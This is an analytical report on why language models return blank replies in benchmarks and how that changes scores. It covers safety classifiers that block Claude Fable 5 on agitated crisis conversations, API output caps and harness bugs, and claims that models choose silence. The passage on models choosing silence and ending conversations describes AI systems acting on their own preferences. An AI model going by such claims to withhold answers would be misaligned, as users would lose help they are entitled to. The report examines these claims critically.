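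The judges agreed with clinicians on individual criteria at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But the scores were only weakly related to whether a clinician would have sent the reply. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and a rough adjustment for length moves Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. The conversations are all simulated and in English, and the criteria assume US crisis services.

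### What the logs rule out

Every blank reply had a success status and no error message, so the harness hadn't stored failed requests as empty strings. The affected turns also had a content-filter flag, which is the strongest evidence because Anthropic's API returns the stop reason `end_turn` instead when Claude ends its turn early.

But the flag had passed through a gateway, and gateways may translate other stop reasons into `content_filter`, as LiteLLM's *Output* describes. The flag therefore doesn't show who ran the filter, and it may not even rule out a refusal by the model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both have the stop reason `refusal`, although other Anthropic documentation says that the model's refusals arrive as text.

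The gateway billed for output tokens it didn't deliver, with a median of 3 and a maximum of 300 per blank answer. Fable 5 hadn't run out of tokens while reasoning, because its cap was 4,096. At least half of the blanks used three tokens or fewer, which is too few for a finished answer that a parser then lost. But the token count can't distinguish a filter from an early stop, because Claude's early stops also use two or three tokens.

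The blanks took a median of 2.7 seconds and Fable 5's real answers took 16.8. A timeout or a stalled connection would have made the blanks slower than the answers. The short wait also makes it unlikely that Fable 5 usually wrote a full answer that a filter then removed. But a short wait alone isn't a reliable sign of a filter. *I tried out Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, describes a blocked request that took 6.0 seconds on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, while a one-sentence answer took 5.4.

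The researchers also checked how two other Claude models had handled the same 162 conversations with the same route, client and decoding settings. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all of them and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 161. This rules out a general fault in the harness or connection, and a gateway filter that treats all Claude models alike. The remaining possible causes are Fable 5 itself and any filter that applies specifically to it.

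### Why the researchers suspected a fixed filter

Fable 5 left 66 tasks blank at least once, and 46 of them were blank in all three runs, at the same turns each time. It ran at temperature 1, the only setting that AWS's *Claude Fable 5* allows. It answered 652 tasks in every run, and none of them produced identical text across the runs. The researchers inferred that a deterministic filter checked each conversation before the model could generate an answer, which involves random sampling. The same conversation would always get the same result from the filter, and the model would answer only if the conversation passed.

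Of the 718 tasks, 46 were blank in all three runs. If every attempt had the same independent 7.5% chance of a blank, we would expect only about 0.3 such tasks (718 × 0.075³), so the cause must depend heavily on the conversation. The exact match between the blank outputs is weaker evidence, because two empty strings always match.

An early stop can also depend on the conversation, but it would probably produce more prompts that are blank only some of the time. If the stop token's probability varied evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, tasks with one, two and three blanks would be equally common, at about 22 each. The actual counts were 16, 4 and 46. Together with the flag, these counts make a filter much more likely than an early stop. A deterministic filter could still have produced the 20 tasks with only one or two blanks, because Fable 5's earlier replies differed between runs and the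 filter may have read them.

The token counts fit less well with a gate that acts before the model runs. AWS says it doesn't charge for output when a request is blocked before generation starts, but does charge for tokens generated before a later block. Classmethod's blocked request had a count of zero. A count of three could be a bookkeeping quirk, but a count of 300 suggests that the model had begun to reason or write. Perhaps the filter checks the conversation while the model is starting its reply, and stops the reply if the check flags a problem. That would explain the consistent blanks and the varying token counts, but it is a guess.

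### Anthropic or the gateway?

The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the gateway had run the filter, since the result would look the same either way. The pattern of blank answers suggests it was Anthropic, which lists Fable 5 among the models whose safety classifiers can block a request, but not Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, the two models that answered. A gateway would have needed a special rule for Fable 5 to produce the same pattern.

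The published purposes of those classifiers fit less well, because in June 2026 Anthropic named only four categories, and none concerned distress or violence. But a block could also have no category, and Anthropic has since added `general_harms`, so its filter could still have been responsible, and on balance it seems the likelier source. The original stop reason and its category might have settled the matter, as might sending the 46 persistently blank tasks directly to Anthropic.

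### Which conversations came back blank

The blank rate varied widely between the benchmark's 23 categories. The table shows nine of them. Each task had three attempts, so the last column gives the smallest number of tasks that could have produced the blanks.

| Category | Blank attempts | Rate | Fewest tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation pattern | 39 of 114 | 34.2% | 13 of 38 |
| Trauma-triggered distress | 18 of 87 | 20.7% | 6 of 29 |
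| Uncontrolled anger | 17 of 111 | 15.3% | 6 of 37 |
| Psychosis | 14 of 108 | 13.0% | 5 of 36 |
| Cultural or spiritual crisis | 13 of 114 | 11.4% | 5 of 38 |
| After a suicide attempt | 12 of 114 | 10.5% | 4 of 38 |
| Suicidal ideation | 1 of 120 | 0.8% | 1 of 40 |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 1 of 120 | 0.8% | 1 of 40 |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

The researchers conclude that the filter reacts to agitation and hostility rather than danger, so it blanks replies to agitated users but lets through replies to users with a suicide plan. The difference in blank rates between escalation and suicide planning is probably real. Their significance tests treat the attempts as independent, even though 46 tasks accounted for 138 of the 162 blanks. But even counting by task, a difference as large as 13 of 38 against 1 of 40 would arise by chance less than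 once in 1,000 times. The order of the middle categories is much less certain, because a handful of conversations could account for each rate.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Conversations with people who had already attempted suicide were blank more often than average, although these people are at serious risk. The benchmark also labels each conversation by stage. Conversations in which the user was planning harm were blank 17.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% when the user was only contemplating it. About 105 of the 162 blanks came from the planning stage, but almost none of those were in the suicide planning category, so the filter may react to some other kind of plan.

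Some of these users may have been threatening other people. A user who is furious and plans to hurt a relative is both agitated and dangerous, so the category rates can't show whether the filter detects agitation or danger. Explicitly harmful conversations had a blank rate of 7.7%, barely above the 7.0% for borderline ones, which is evidence against a filter for harmful intent in general. But those labels don't separate violence against others from self-harm. Half of the benchmark's conversations are for public release, so outsiders should be able to read many of the affected ones and check whether they involve threats to others.

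What a real user sees also depends on the product. By default, Anthropic's apps pass a blocked Fable request to an Opus model, but the API does not. Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of the affected conversations, so many app users would probably get a reply where the benchmark recorded a blank answer, though some kinds of block have no fallback.

### Blanks that carried forward

The harness counted a filtered reply as a success, so it never retried one. It also added the empty string to the conversation history before sending the user's next message. Of the 93 turns that followed a blank, 79 (84.9%) were blank too, compared with 33 of the 2,433 turns (1.4%) that followed a real reply. The harness might therefore have caused some of the blanks.

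The empty string may not have caused the later blanks, because the user's original message was also still in the history. Bricken and colleagues say that resending a blocked request fails for this reason. Anthropic tells developers to remove or change the blocked turn before continuing, which the harness didn't do.

To find out whether the harness had started the problem, the researchers counted each unbroken run of blank turns within an attempt as one episode. Of the 176 episodes, 143 began at the first turn, when the history contained no blank to carry forward, and the other 33 began after a real reply. Fourteen episodes ended when the model produced text again, and the other 162 lasted until the final turn. The carried-forward blanks may have prolonged episodes, but they didn't start any.

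Counting episodes doesn't show what share of final turns would have been blank with a better harness. The researchers treat 7.5% as the upper limit for that rate, and their figures imply a lower limit of 3.9%, because only 79 blank turns followed another blank, so at least 83 of the 162 blank final turns did not. The category rates could be distorted too, because they count final turns rather than episodes, and blanks have more chances to carry forward in categories with more long conversations.

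### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The newer Claude Fable 5.1 returned a blank final turn on only 37 of 2,154 attempts, or 1.7%. It scored higher than Fable 5 overall but lower on the tasks both models answered.

| How the score treats blanks | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every blank scores zero | 0.694 | 0.716 |
| Replies only, for each model separately | 0.753 | 0.728 |
| Only the 668 tasks that both answered | 0.749 | 0.726 |

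On the shared tasks, Fable 5 led by 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.031. Fable 5.1's higher overall score therefore came from answering more often, not from giving better answers. Scoring only the replies would move Fable 5 from 16th place to about seventh among the 25 models.

The overall score is the better guide for choosing an API to use without a fallback. The shared tasks are better for comparing the answers themselves, but they leave out 50 conversations on which the two versions might have compared differently. Part of the 0.023 could also reflect the length of the replies rather than their quality.

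The difference in blank rates between the model versions may come from their filters, because Anthropic changes its filters while a model is in use. Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, and access stopped three days later because of US export controls. It returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5.1 did not reach Bedrock until September 1, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). If the researchers tested Fable 5 earlier in the summer, its blanks may partly reflect an older filter. Running both versions on the same day would show how much of the difference remains.

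## Does a blank show that the model chose silence?

*DistressBench* names a filter as the suspected cause. Rayan Pal, who has collected blank replies from several companies' models, thinks the models themselves are the cause. In preprints and posts from December 2025 to March 2026, Pal argues that a model may return nothing because it has reached a limit on what it can represent, or because it prefers silence to making something up.

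*VisionTrap* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions about images, also reports blanks as behavior. It describes 39 blank replies from GPT-4o under the heading "Non-Response Behavior", alongside cases where models declined in words. The heading fairly describes what the researchers received, but it doesn't show whether the model, a filter or the harness produced the blanks.

### What Pal reports

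Pal (2025), in *Textual Emergence and the Void*, asked GPT-5.1 to predict exactly how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would answer five questions on subjects such as consciousness and deception. Four predictions came back as empty strings, as in an earlier run of the same test. The fifth was an 807-character refusal stating that the two models are separate systems. Pal concludes that GPT-5.1 can discuss consciousness but can't represent how a differently built model would discuss it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, predicted GPT-4.1's answers with 80% accuracy.

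In February 2026, Pal posted results for more models under the name rayanpal_. The requests used temperature 0, no system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives a model) and very low limits on output length.

| Model | Output cap | Prompts | Blank replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 18 Semitic terms | All 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | Factual controls | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 18 characters for concepts such as emptiness and goodness | All 18 |
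| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The same kind of characters | 5 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | Various | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | Various, including "Hello" | All |

The March preprint *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* tested a system prompt that told the model to become whatever concept the user named and to output only what that concept would say. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both returned nothing for concepts like the void, but answered normally for control concepts. Readers who discussed the paper online quote it as reporting blanks in 30 out of 30 runs for the main prompts.

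So two models from different companies went blank on the same kind of prompt, under instructions that otherwise produced answers. A random server fault wouldn't cause that pattern, but the two models may have gone blank for different reasons.

### GPT and the output cap

An API fault is a simpler explanation for the December and February GPT results than a limit on what the model can represent. The February tests used OpenAI's Chat Completions API with `max_completion_tokens` set to 100, and several users have reported that this API withholds unfinished answers when a reply reaches the cap. A participant in the *Responses API* thread, also from February 2026, describes the same fault and adds that it affects replies that aren't streamed.

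If that happened here, long answers would come back blank and short ones would arrive intact. A factual control probably needs only a few words, but a full prediction of what Claude would say about its own consciousness could easily exceed the December cap of 400 tokens. The one reply that arrived also fits this explanation, because its 807 characters of English are only about 200 tokens.

Withholding would also explain why Pal saw the same model behave differently when a request took a different route through the API. GPT-5.4 showed the same difference between OpenAI's two APIs even on a question about relativity, though Pal interprets the difference as one of alignment.

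Pal puts the probability of getting the December result by chance at 2.4%, but that figure depends on how often blanks normally occur. If each reply had an even chance of being blank, four or more blanks in five would happen about 19% of the time. To get 2.4%, the normal rate would have to be about 28%. Ruling out chance would still leave the cap as a possible cause, since a cap that blanks every long answer isn't random either.

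The replication instructions list the 400-token cap among the exact settings, with a warning that any change may affect the result. That is a problem for Pal's theory, because an inability to represent Claude shouldn't depend on how many tokens GPT-5.1 is allowed to use. The reported accuracy of 0% is also questionable, because it counts the blanks as failed predictions, although GPT-5.1 may have been partway through a good one when it reached the cap.

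### A reader removes the cap

One reader of the March preprint tried the prompt "Be the void." through OpenRouter, using the paper's system prompt but no output cap. The reply was "∅", the symbol for the empty set, and the usage record listed 153 reasoning tokens. When the reader capped output at 100 tokens, the model used all 100 on reasoning and the reply was blank. The reader didn't name the model, but the cap suggests it was GPT-5.2.

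This shows that a cap can turn a very short answer to Pal's prompt into a blank. It doesn't show that the cap caused Pal's blanks, because the reader's settings probably differed from Pal's. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model doesn't reason by default, and it accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. A request that sets a temperature with reasoning on should return an error. So if Pal's requests at temperature 0 went through, GPT-5.2 probably hadn't reasoned.

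OpenAI's rule may not cover GPT-5.2-codex. Sample code in the *Responses API* thread sets the temperature to 0 for that model, which still returned only reasoning. For ordinary GPT-5.2, though, hidden reasoning is a weaker explanation of the March blanks than the reader's test suggests.

Withheld text is also a less convincing explanation here than in the December test. The API would withhold an answer to "Be the void." only if it ran past the cap, and a model speaking as the void will probably be brief. An immediate stop is therefore a serious possibility for GPT-5.2 in the March experiment.

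The March abstract also claims "token-budget independence", meaning that the blanks don't depend on the cap, which directly contradicts the cap explanation. If GPT-5.2 returned blanks under a cap of several thousand tokens, with the finish reason `stop` and only two or three output tokens, the cap couldn't be the cause. But the abstract doesn't give the caps or the stop reasons, or say whether the claim rests on both models. The size of the caps matters because raising the cap from 50 to 100 tokens, for example, would have made no difference to the reader's request, which needed more than 153. And even a convincing result for Claude wouldn't rule out the cap as the cause of GPT's blanks.

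### Claude and Gemini

Gemini 3 Flash is the easiest case to explain. It returned nothing even for "Hello", a prompt well within what a language model can represent. Gemini 3 models reason before they answer, and a cap of two tokens leaves no room for that. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model without this kind of reasoning, answered everything. "Hello" was effectively a control prompt, and the blank shows that Gemini 3 Flash's results didn't depend on the prompt's content.

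Claude's blank replies need a different explanation. With a cap of one token, Opus 4.6 returned text for 13 of the 18 characters, so it can't have produced hidden reasoning first in those replies, and the cap alone doesn't make every reply blank. For the other five characters, the model may have generated the stop token immediately, as Pal's theory requires.

But a one-token cap can also hide an answer that has just begun. If Claude's first token is a line break, the harness may trim it and record an empty string. If the token holds only part of a Chinese character or a rare symbol, the decoder may be unable to display it. A prompt of a single Chinese character makes such openings more likely than an English question would. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Pal describes as a shift in a boundary, might therefore be only a change in how the models tend to begin an answer.

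Anthropic's stop reason would normally distinguish an answer cut short by the token cap from an immediate stop. With a cap of one token, it could mislead, because Claude's documented early stops use two or three tokens. Raising the cap to 50 would be a better test, because an answer that had been cut short would then appear, while an immediate stop would still be blank.

An immediate stop plausibly explains Claude's blank output in the March experiment. The reports of withheld text are all about OpenAI, and a request to speak as the void isn't something a safety filter would obviously block. If the stop reason was `end_turn` and the token limit was generous, the blank came from the model.

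### Three ways to read an immediate stop

If the logs confirm that a model generated the stop token first, it may have been following its instructions. The system prompt asked for only what the concept would express, and the void expresses nothing, so an empty reply is arguably the best answer. The reader's "∅" looks like another attempt at the same task, this time with visible output.

According to the March abstract, the paper separates this effect from ordinary instruction-following, and the blanks partly persisted despite attempts to break them. More concepts also came back blank, according to the abstract, when the prompt explicitly allowed silence. So the instructions had at least some influence on where the blanks occurred.

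Alternatively, the stop token may have been only slightly more probable than the other tokens, which would be enough to produce 30 blanks in 30 runs at temperature 0. A model asked for the capital of France in one word will almost always output "Paris" even at temperature 1. Pal's runs can't show whether the blank would be nearly as consistent at that temperature.

One control result hints at how narrow the margins might be. Readers quote the paper as reporting one blank in 30 runs of GPT-5.2 for the concept "thunder", which it attributes to small numerical differences between runs at temperature 0. Such differences can change the result only if two tokens are almost equally probable. If that explanation is right, the stop token was nearly tied for first place on a prompt that was supposed to produce an answer. (The answer may also have been unusually long that time and hit the cap.)

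The interpretation closest to Pal's is that the model has a stable tendency to stop when certain subjects come up. If so, the blanks should persist when someone rewords the prompt, samples at a normal temperature or asks for a sentence about the void. Even such a tendency wouldn't show that the model had found a limit to its understanding, since training on a few empty answers could also produce it.

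### How easily a model learns to be silent

*The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026) measured how likely two small open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 billion), were to stop immediately. The 60 test prompts included ordinary questions, requests for silence and odd cases such as an empty prompt. For most prompts, the probability was roughly one in several billion.

Asking for silence made an immediate stop only slightly more likely. "Your response should be empty" raised the probability to 0.58%, and the most effective wording for Gemma 2 raised it to 3.34%. Even with that wording, the model's most likely first token was a line break. If the model then stopped, the reply would count as blank, even though the stop token had been much less likely than the line break at the first step. Given the prompt "End this conversation immediately", Gemma 3 was far more likely to begin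 with "Okay, fine." than to stop at once, and after those words it had a 61.3% chance of stopping.

Gemma 3 was then trained on requests for silence paired with empty answers. After five examples, the probability that it would stop immediately on such requests was 86%, and after ten it was 99.7%. The trained model went silent on 38 of the 60 prompts but on none of the 20 ordinary ones. It had learned to obey a particular kind of request, which it could hardly do before.

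GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are much larger than these models, so the percentages don't carry over to them. But the experiment makes a modest explanation of Pal's results more plausible. If a company's training data contained even a few examples in which the right output was nothing, its model might have learned to return nothing when asked. The author attributes the original models' chattiness to a complete lack of such examples. The rapid change is consistent with that explanation, though the author didn't inspect Google's training data.

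### An experiment that would separate them

To test the three readings, someone would have to send Pal's prompts with a cap of several thousand tokens, reasoning off and temperature 1, and save the stop reason and token counts. Each prompt needs perhaps 100 runs, spread over several days. The instructions should vary as well as the concept:

| Request | If the model is obeying | If the stop token barely leads | If the disposition is stable |
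|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompt for the void | Mostly blank | Mostly answered | Mostly blank |
| The same prompt, reworded or translated | Mostly blank | Mostly answered | Mostly blank |
| The original prompt, with an order to write at least one word | Answered | Mostly answered | Often blank |
| "Describe the void in one sentence" | Answered | Answered | Often blank |
| The original prompt for a stone | Mostly blank | Hard to predict | Answered |

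The stone serves as a control because it exists but makes no sound. A model that follows the instructions literally should be as silent for a stone as for the void, whereas Pal's theory is about concepts with no content. Thunder is a poor control for this purpose because it makes an obvious sound.

For GPT-5.2, token probabilities could shorten the experiment. OpenAI lets users request them when reasoning is off. Even if OpenAI hides the stop token, its probability can't exceed what is left after adding up the probabilities of the visible first tokens. If those added up to only 5%, the model would probably have an overwhelming preference for stopping. For Claude, the probability of stopping would have to be estimated by counting blanks. Pal's own tests set the temperature on Opus 4.6, so requests to that model can probably be repeated at temperature 1.

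Research on conversations between models illustrates what evidence for a stable disposition looks like. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. The conversations started in much the same place, but over 20 turns they moved toward regions that differed from model to model.

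Ko and Geiping then checked whether the debate format was responsible. The models still separated when both copies had a neutral role, and conversations repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions. These checks are more persuasive than the separation score, which compares the distance to the nearest other model with the spread of a model's own endings. They treat any score above one as a sign of separation, but the distance in the formula already includes the spread of both groups, so two identical groups would score two. Four of the eight models score less than that. Varying the topic, role and seed is still the right approach, and a claim about silence needs the same kind of variation.

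### Giving the model a way to decline

Choosing silence also implies that the model had another option. In one test in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic's report on testing the model), Claude picked which of two tasks to carry out, and some of the tasks were to do nothing or end the interaction. Claude preferred these to most harmful tasks. It ranked 87.2% of the harmful tasks below the average for doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact.

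In another test, Claude could end conversations with 850 simulated users. It was most likely to do so when users asked for harmful or sexual content or tried to violate someone's privacy, and least likely when they wanted help with code or an explanation of a concept. This is much better evidence of a preference than an empty string, because ending the conversation was a separate action and Claude used it selectively. Anthropic leaves open whether such preferences involve any experience.

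### Near-silence between two Claudes

The same system card contains the best-known case of Claude drifting toward silence. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researcher who set up these experiments recalls that basically every conversation followed this path.

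Many of the late turns contained very little. Anthropic mentions Sanskrit, emoji and "silence in the form of empty space". In one transcript, one copy of Claude writes a praying-hands emoji and "Silence" in brackets, and the other replies "Perfect stillness", also in brackets. These are written descriptions of silence, so an API would return them as ordinary text. A turn containing only spaces or line breaks would be a blank completion, but Anthropic doesn't say how many turns were like that.

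The setup may also have contributed to the near-silence. The software kept prompting both copies for another turn after they had said goodbye, when they had little left to respond to. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before any spiritual exchange or meditative silence.

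Later models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes Anthropic's tests of several Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each:

| Model | Reported ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blissful affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single emoji | About 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
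| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Empty or whitespace-only exchanges were a minor outcome for every model. Opus 4.6, the model that returned blanks to Pal, usually sent an emoji rather than nothing, even after a conversation had run out of content. This is some evidence against a general tendency toward silence, though it can't rule out a narrower one for prompts about the void.

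According to the summary, the blissful ending disappears from the 4.5 models onward. But *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached the spiritual and symbolic phases in conversations of 60 messages, as did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two sets of tests used different prompts and may have defined the phases differently. Either way, the endings in Anthropic's own tests vary so much between Claude models that a fixed limit on what language models can express is an unlikely cause.

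## How much do blanks change benchmark results?

Anyone scoring a benchmark has to decide how to treat blank answers, whatever their cause. They usually count a blank as wrong, leave it out, send the prompt again, or report it separately from right and wrong answers. When there are many blanks, this choice can change a score by more than the gap between the best and worst leading models.

### Common scoring rules

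Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, counts blanks as wrong by default. Its text-matching scorers give an empty or whitespace-only reply a zero and the label `no_response`, according to UK AISI's *Scorers*. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, gives the main argument for this rule, which is that every model is scored on the same number of questions, so none can raise its score by skipping the hard ones. But the benchmark also counts software errors and lost results as wrong, even though they have nothing to do with medical knowledge.

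Other projects leave blanks out of their scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excluded blank replies, refusals and answers that its software couldn't read. This removed 71 of 102,048 results, so it made almost no difference overall. The paper gives the share of replies scored for each model and benchmark, so readers can check whether the exclusions were concentrated in a few of them.

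A software setting can change the scoring rule without the researcher noticing. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a model gets one answer right and one wrong, a third sample hits an error, and the grading model's verdict on a fourth is unreadable. The reported accuracy is 1/2, which excludes the last two samples. If the third sample failed while the model was still working, and the researcher has chosen to score such failures, the accuracy is 1/3. When a reply is filtered, Inspect normally scores whatever text the model produced, but one option turns the reply into an error, which removes it from the score.

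### The range of possible scores

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, and a model answers n of them and gets k right. The share answered is c = n/N, and the answered-only score is A = k/n. Counting every blank as wrong gives

k/N = (n/N) × (k/n) = c × A

The score the model would have received if every answer had arrived can't be lower than this. It is highest if all the missing answers would have been right:

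c × A ≤ true score ≤ c × A + (1 − c)

The range is therefore exactly as wide as the share of blanks.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessMathBench-XL*, tested models on 800 mathematical problems drawn from papers on wireless communications. Two preview versions of Google's models returned many blanks:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blank replies | 196 of 800 | 350 of 800 |
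| Answered-only score | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Correct answers | 541 | 402 |
| Score if every blank is wrong | 67.6% | 50.3% |
| Score if every blank is right | 92.1% | 94.0% |

The two models score almost the same on the questions they answered, but they are 17 points apart if blanks count as wrong. At the bottom of its range, Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank below Qwen2.5-72B, a much older open model that scored 73.6%. At the top, it would beat GPT-5-mini, which had the study's highest score, 91.25%.

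A larger benchmark wouldn't narrow this range if the blank rate stayed the same, although it would shrink the usual margin of error. For the 604 problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered, that margin is about 2.4 points either way, but it covers only chance variation in those answers. Reporting the result as "89.6% ± 2.4" would make it look far more precise than it is.

It can help to calculate how many of the missing answers would have to be correct to change a conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.88% on the same test with a high token cap. To match it, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed 154 of its 196 missing answers, or 79%, to be correct. That is quite plausible if the blanks were on ordinary problems, since the model got 90% of the others right, but much less plausible if they were on the hardest ones.

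Li and colleagues excluded both preview models from their main comparison. They published the models' blank counts and answered-only scores separately and based no claims on them. This seems right, because either model could have ranked near the top of the table or much lower. The researchers concluded that the API was probably at fault, not the token cap, because the blank replies had an empty finish reason rather than `length`. The study ran hosted models through OpenRouter, so the fault could have been there or at Google.

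*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, similarly left out Qwen 3.8 27B after 67 blanks in 284 replies. Excluding a model keeps its blanks from distorting the ranking, but it also hides a result that matters to anyone planning to use the service, so a paper should still report the blank count.

A benchmark score can still be unreliable when few replies are blank. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 41.25% on WirelessMathBench-XL, less than half its score with a cap of 16,384. Only 21 of its 800 replies were blank at the lower cap, and excluding them would have raised the score to just 42.4%. The blanks were mainly useful as a warning that the cap had probably cut most of the other replies short. Those replies averaged 435 characters, compared with 2,261 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

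### When blanks depend on the question

The answered-only score is a fair estimate if blanks fall on questions at random. Let q be the share of the missing answers that would have been right. The error in the answered-only score is then

A − true score = (1 − c) × (A − q)

Suppose a benchmark has 800 ordinary questions and 200 hard ones, and a model can correctly answer 90% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the hard ones. Its true score is 80%. If a token cap causes blank answers to half of the hard questions, the model gets 760 of the remaining 900 right. Excluding the blanks gives a score of 84.4%, about four points too high, while counting them as wrong gives 76%, four points too low.

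The answered-only score can also be too low. If a filter blocks biology questions and the model is unusually good at biology, q is higher than A, and dropping the blanks excludes some of the questions the model is best at.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) shows how a technical limit can change which cases a model is scored on. The study gave ten models hospital patients' records, including medical images. Claude accepted at most 100 images, so it responded in only 65–66% of cases, while Gemini responded in 99–100%. The study then scored each model on the cases it had answered. Patients with hundreds of images may well be harder to diagnose, in which case Claude was scored on an easier set of patients than Gemini.

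Even a random server fault can affect some questions more than others if the harness sends them in a fixed order. For example, an hour of blanks during the chemistry section would affect only the chemistry results. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, randomized the order of its questions and repeats, which spreads such blanks across topics.

One way to compare models despite blanks is to score them only on the questions they all answered. Foster and colleagues tried this with LALA's human-graded scores, keeping 187 of 222 questions. No model's score changed by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same, so blanks hadn't distorted that ranking much. Blanks had a much larger effect in LALA's second run, where Ministral Reasoning's many failures counted as zero. Using only shared questions also means that one model's blank removes every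 model's answer to that question, including good ones, which lowered Gemini's score from 64.4% to 63.4%. The remaining questions may also be easier or less varied than the original benchmark.

### How 136 blanks changed a result tenfold

A blank can also count as evidence of something other than failure. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Žatuchin, 2026) studied which brands language models recommend. For part of the data, Žatuchin sent 250 questions about brands in five industries to GPT-5.2, five times each. Of the 1,250 replies, 136 were blank, with no error recorded.

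One of the measures was "abstinence", the share of replies that name no brand. A blank names no brand, so an earlier version of the analysis had counted all 136 as abstaining. The later version compares three rules:

| Treatment of the blanks | Replies that name no brand | Brands per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the blank replies | 1.97% | 3.89 |
| Leave out every question that had a blank | 1.25% | 3.95 |
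| Count blanks as naming no brand | 12.48% | 3.49 |

The abstinence rate is ten times as high under the last rule as under the second. The figures imply that only about 20 real answers named no brand, so most of the replies counted as abstaining were blank. The average number of brands per reply changed much less. Under all three rules, GPT-5.2 named more brands than Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 3.01.

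The blanks were concentrated in 43 of the 250 questions, 13 of which came back blank all five times. In health technology, 64 of 250 replies were blank, compared with three of 250 in e-commerce. The answers that did arrive for the affected questions had a median length of 4,104 characters, compared with 2,654 for the other questions. Leaving out the blanks therefore gives too little weight to health technology and to questions that need long answers.

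Žatuchin attributes the blanks to the study's cap of 1,024 tokens. The data also fit the reports that OpenAI's Chat Completions API withholds answers that reach the cap. An English answer of 4,104 characters is roughly 1,000 tokens, so many answers would have reached the cap. Under the same cap, 83.1% of Gemini's answers stopped mid-sentence, but only 2.2% of GPT-5.2's did.

### A ranking that depends on filters

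*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in collections of old documents. Some versions of the puzzles stated the question, and others left the model to infer it. One measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's reported facts that were correct with the share of the correct facts that it found, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Filters blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, and one more failed in transit. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, some of which were among the hardest. Its average over all 600 was 0.023, the lowest of any model. If every attempt had been answered, that average could have been anywhere from 0.02 to 1.00, so the test gives almost no information about how well it would have done overall.

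Blanks affected other Claude models' scores less, but still changed their order. The answered-only column below shows the overall score divided by the share of puzzles answered.

| Model | Puzzles answered | F1 with missing answers as zero | Answered-only F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 600 | 0.680 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 445 | 0.669 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
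| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Haiku 4.5 ranks first of the four models if missing answers count as zero, and last if they are excluded. Fable 5 would move from 23rd of the 25 models to about fourth. *DistressBench* had a similar reversal between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The blocks also depended on how the puzzle was written. Opus 5 answered none of the 120 puzzles in formal notation but most of those in prose. Anyone using these results to compare the model's skill with formal and ordinary language would be measuring how often the filter blocked each format.

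Eisner calls the blocked attempts "missing mass" and correctly treats the affected scores as lower bounds. But the main table still sorts the models by those scores, so a reader who skips the explanation will see Fable 5.1 in last place. Listing heavily filtered models in a separate group would be clearer.

### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on what the score is supposed to measure:

| What the score should measure | How to treat a blank |
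|---|---|
| How often users of an API get a correct answer | Count it as wrong |
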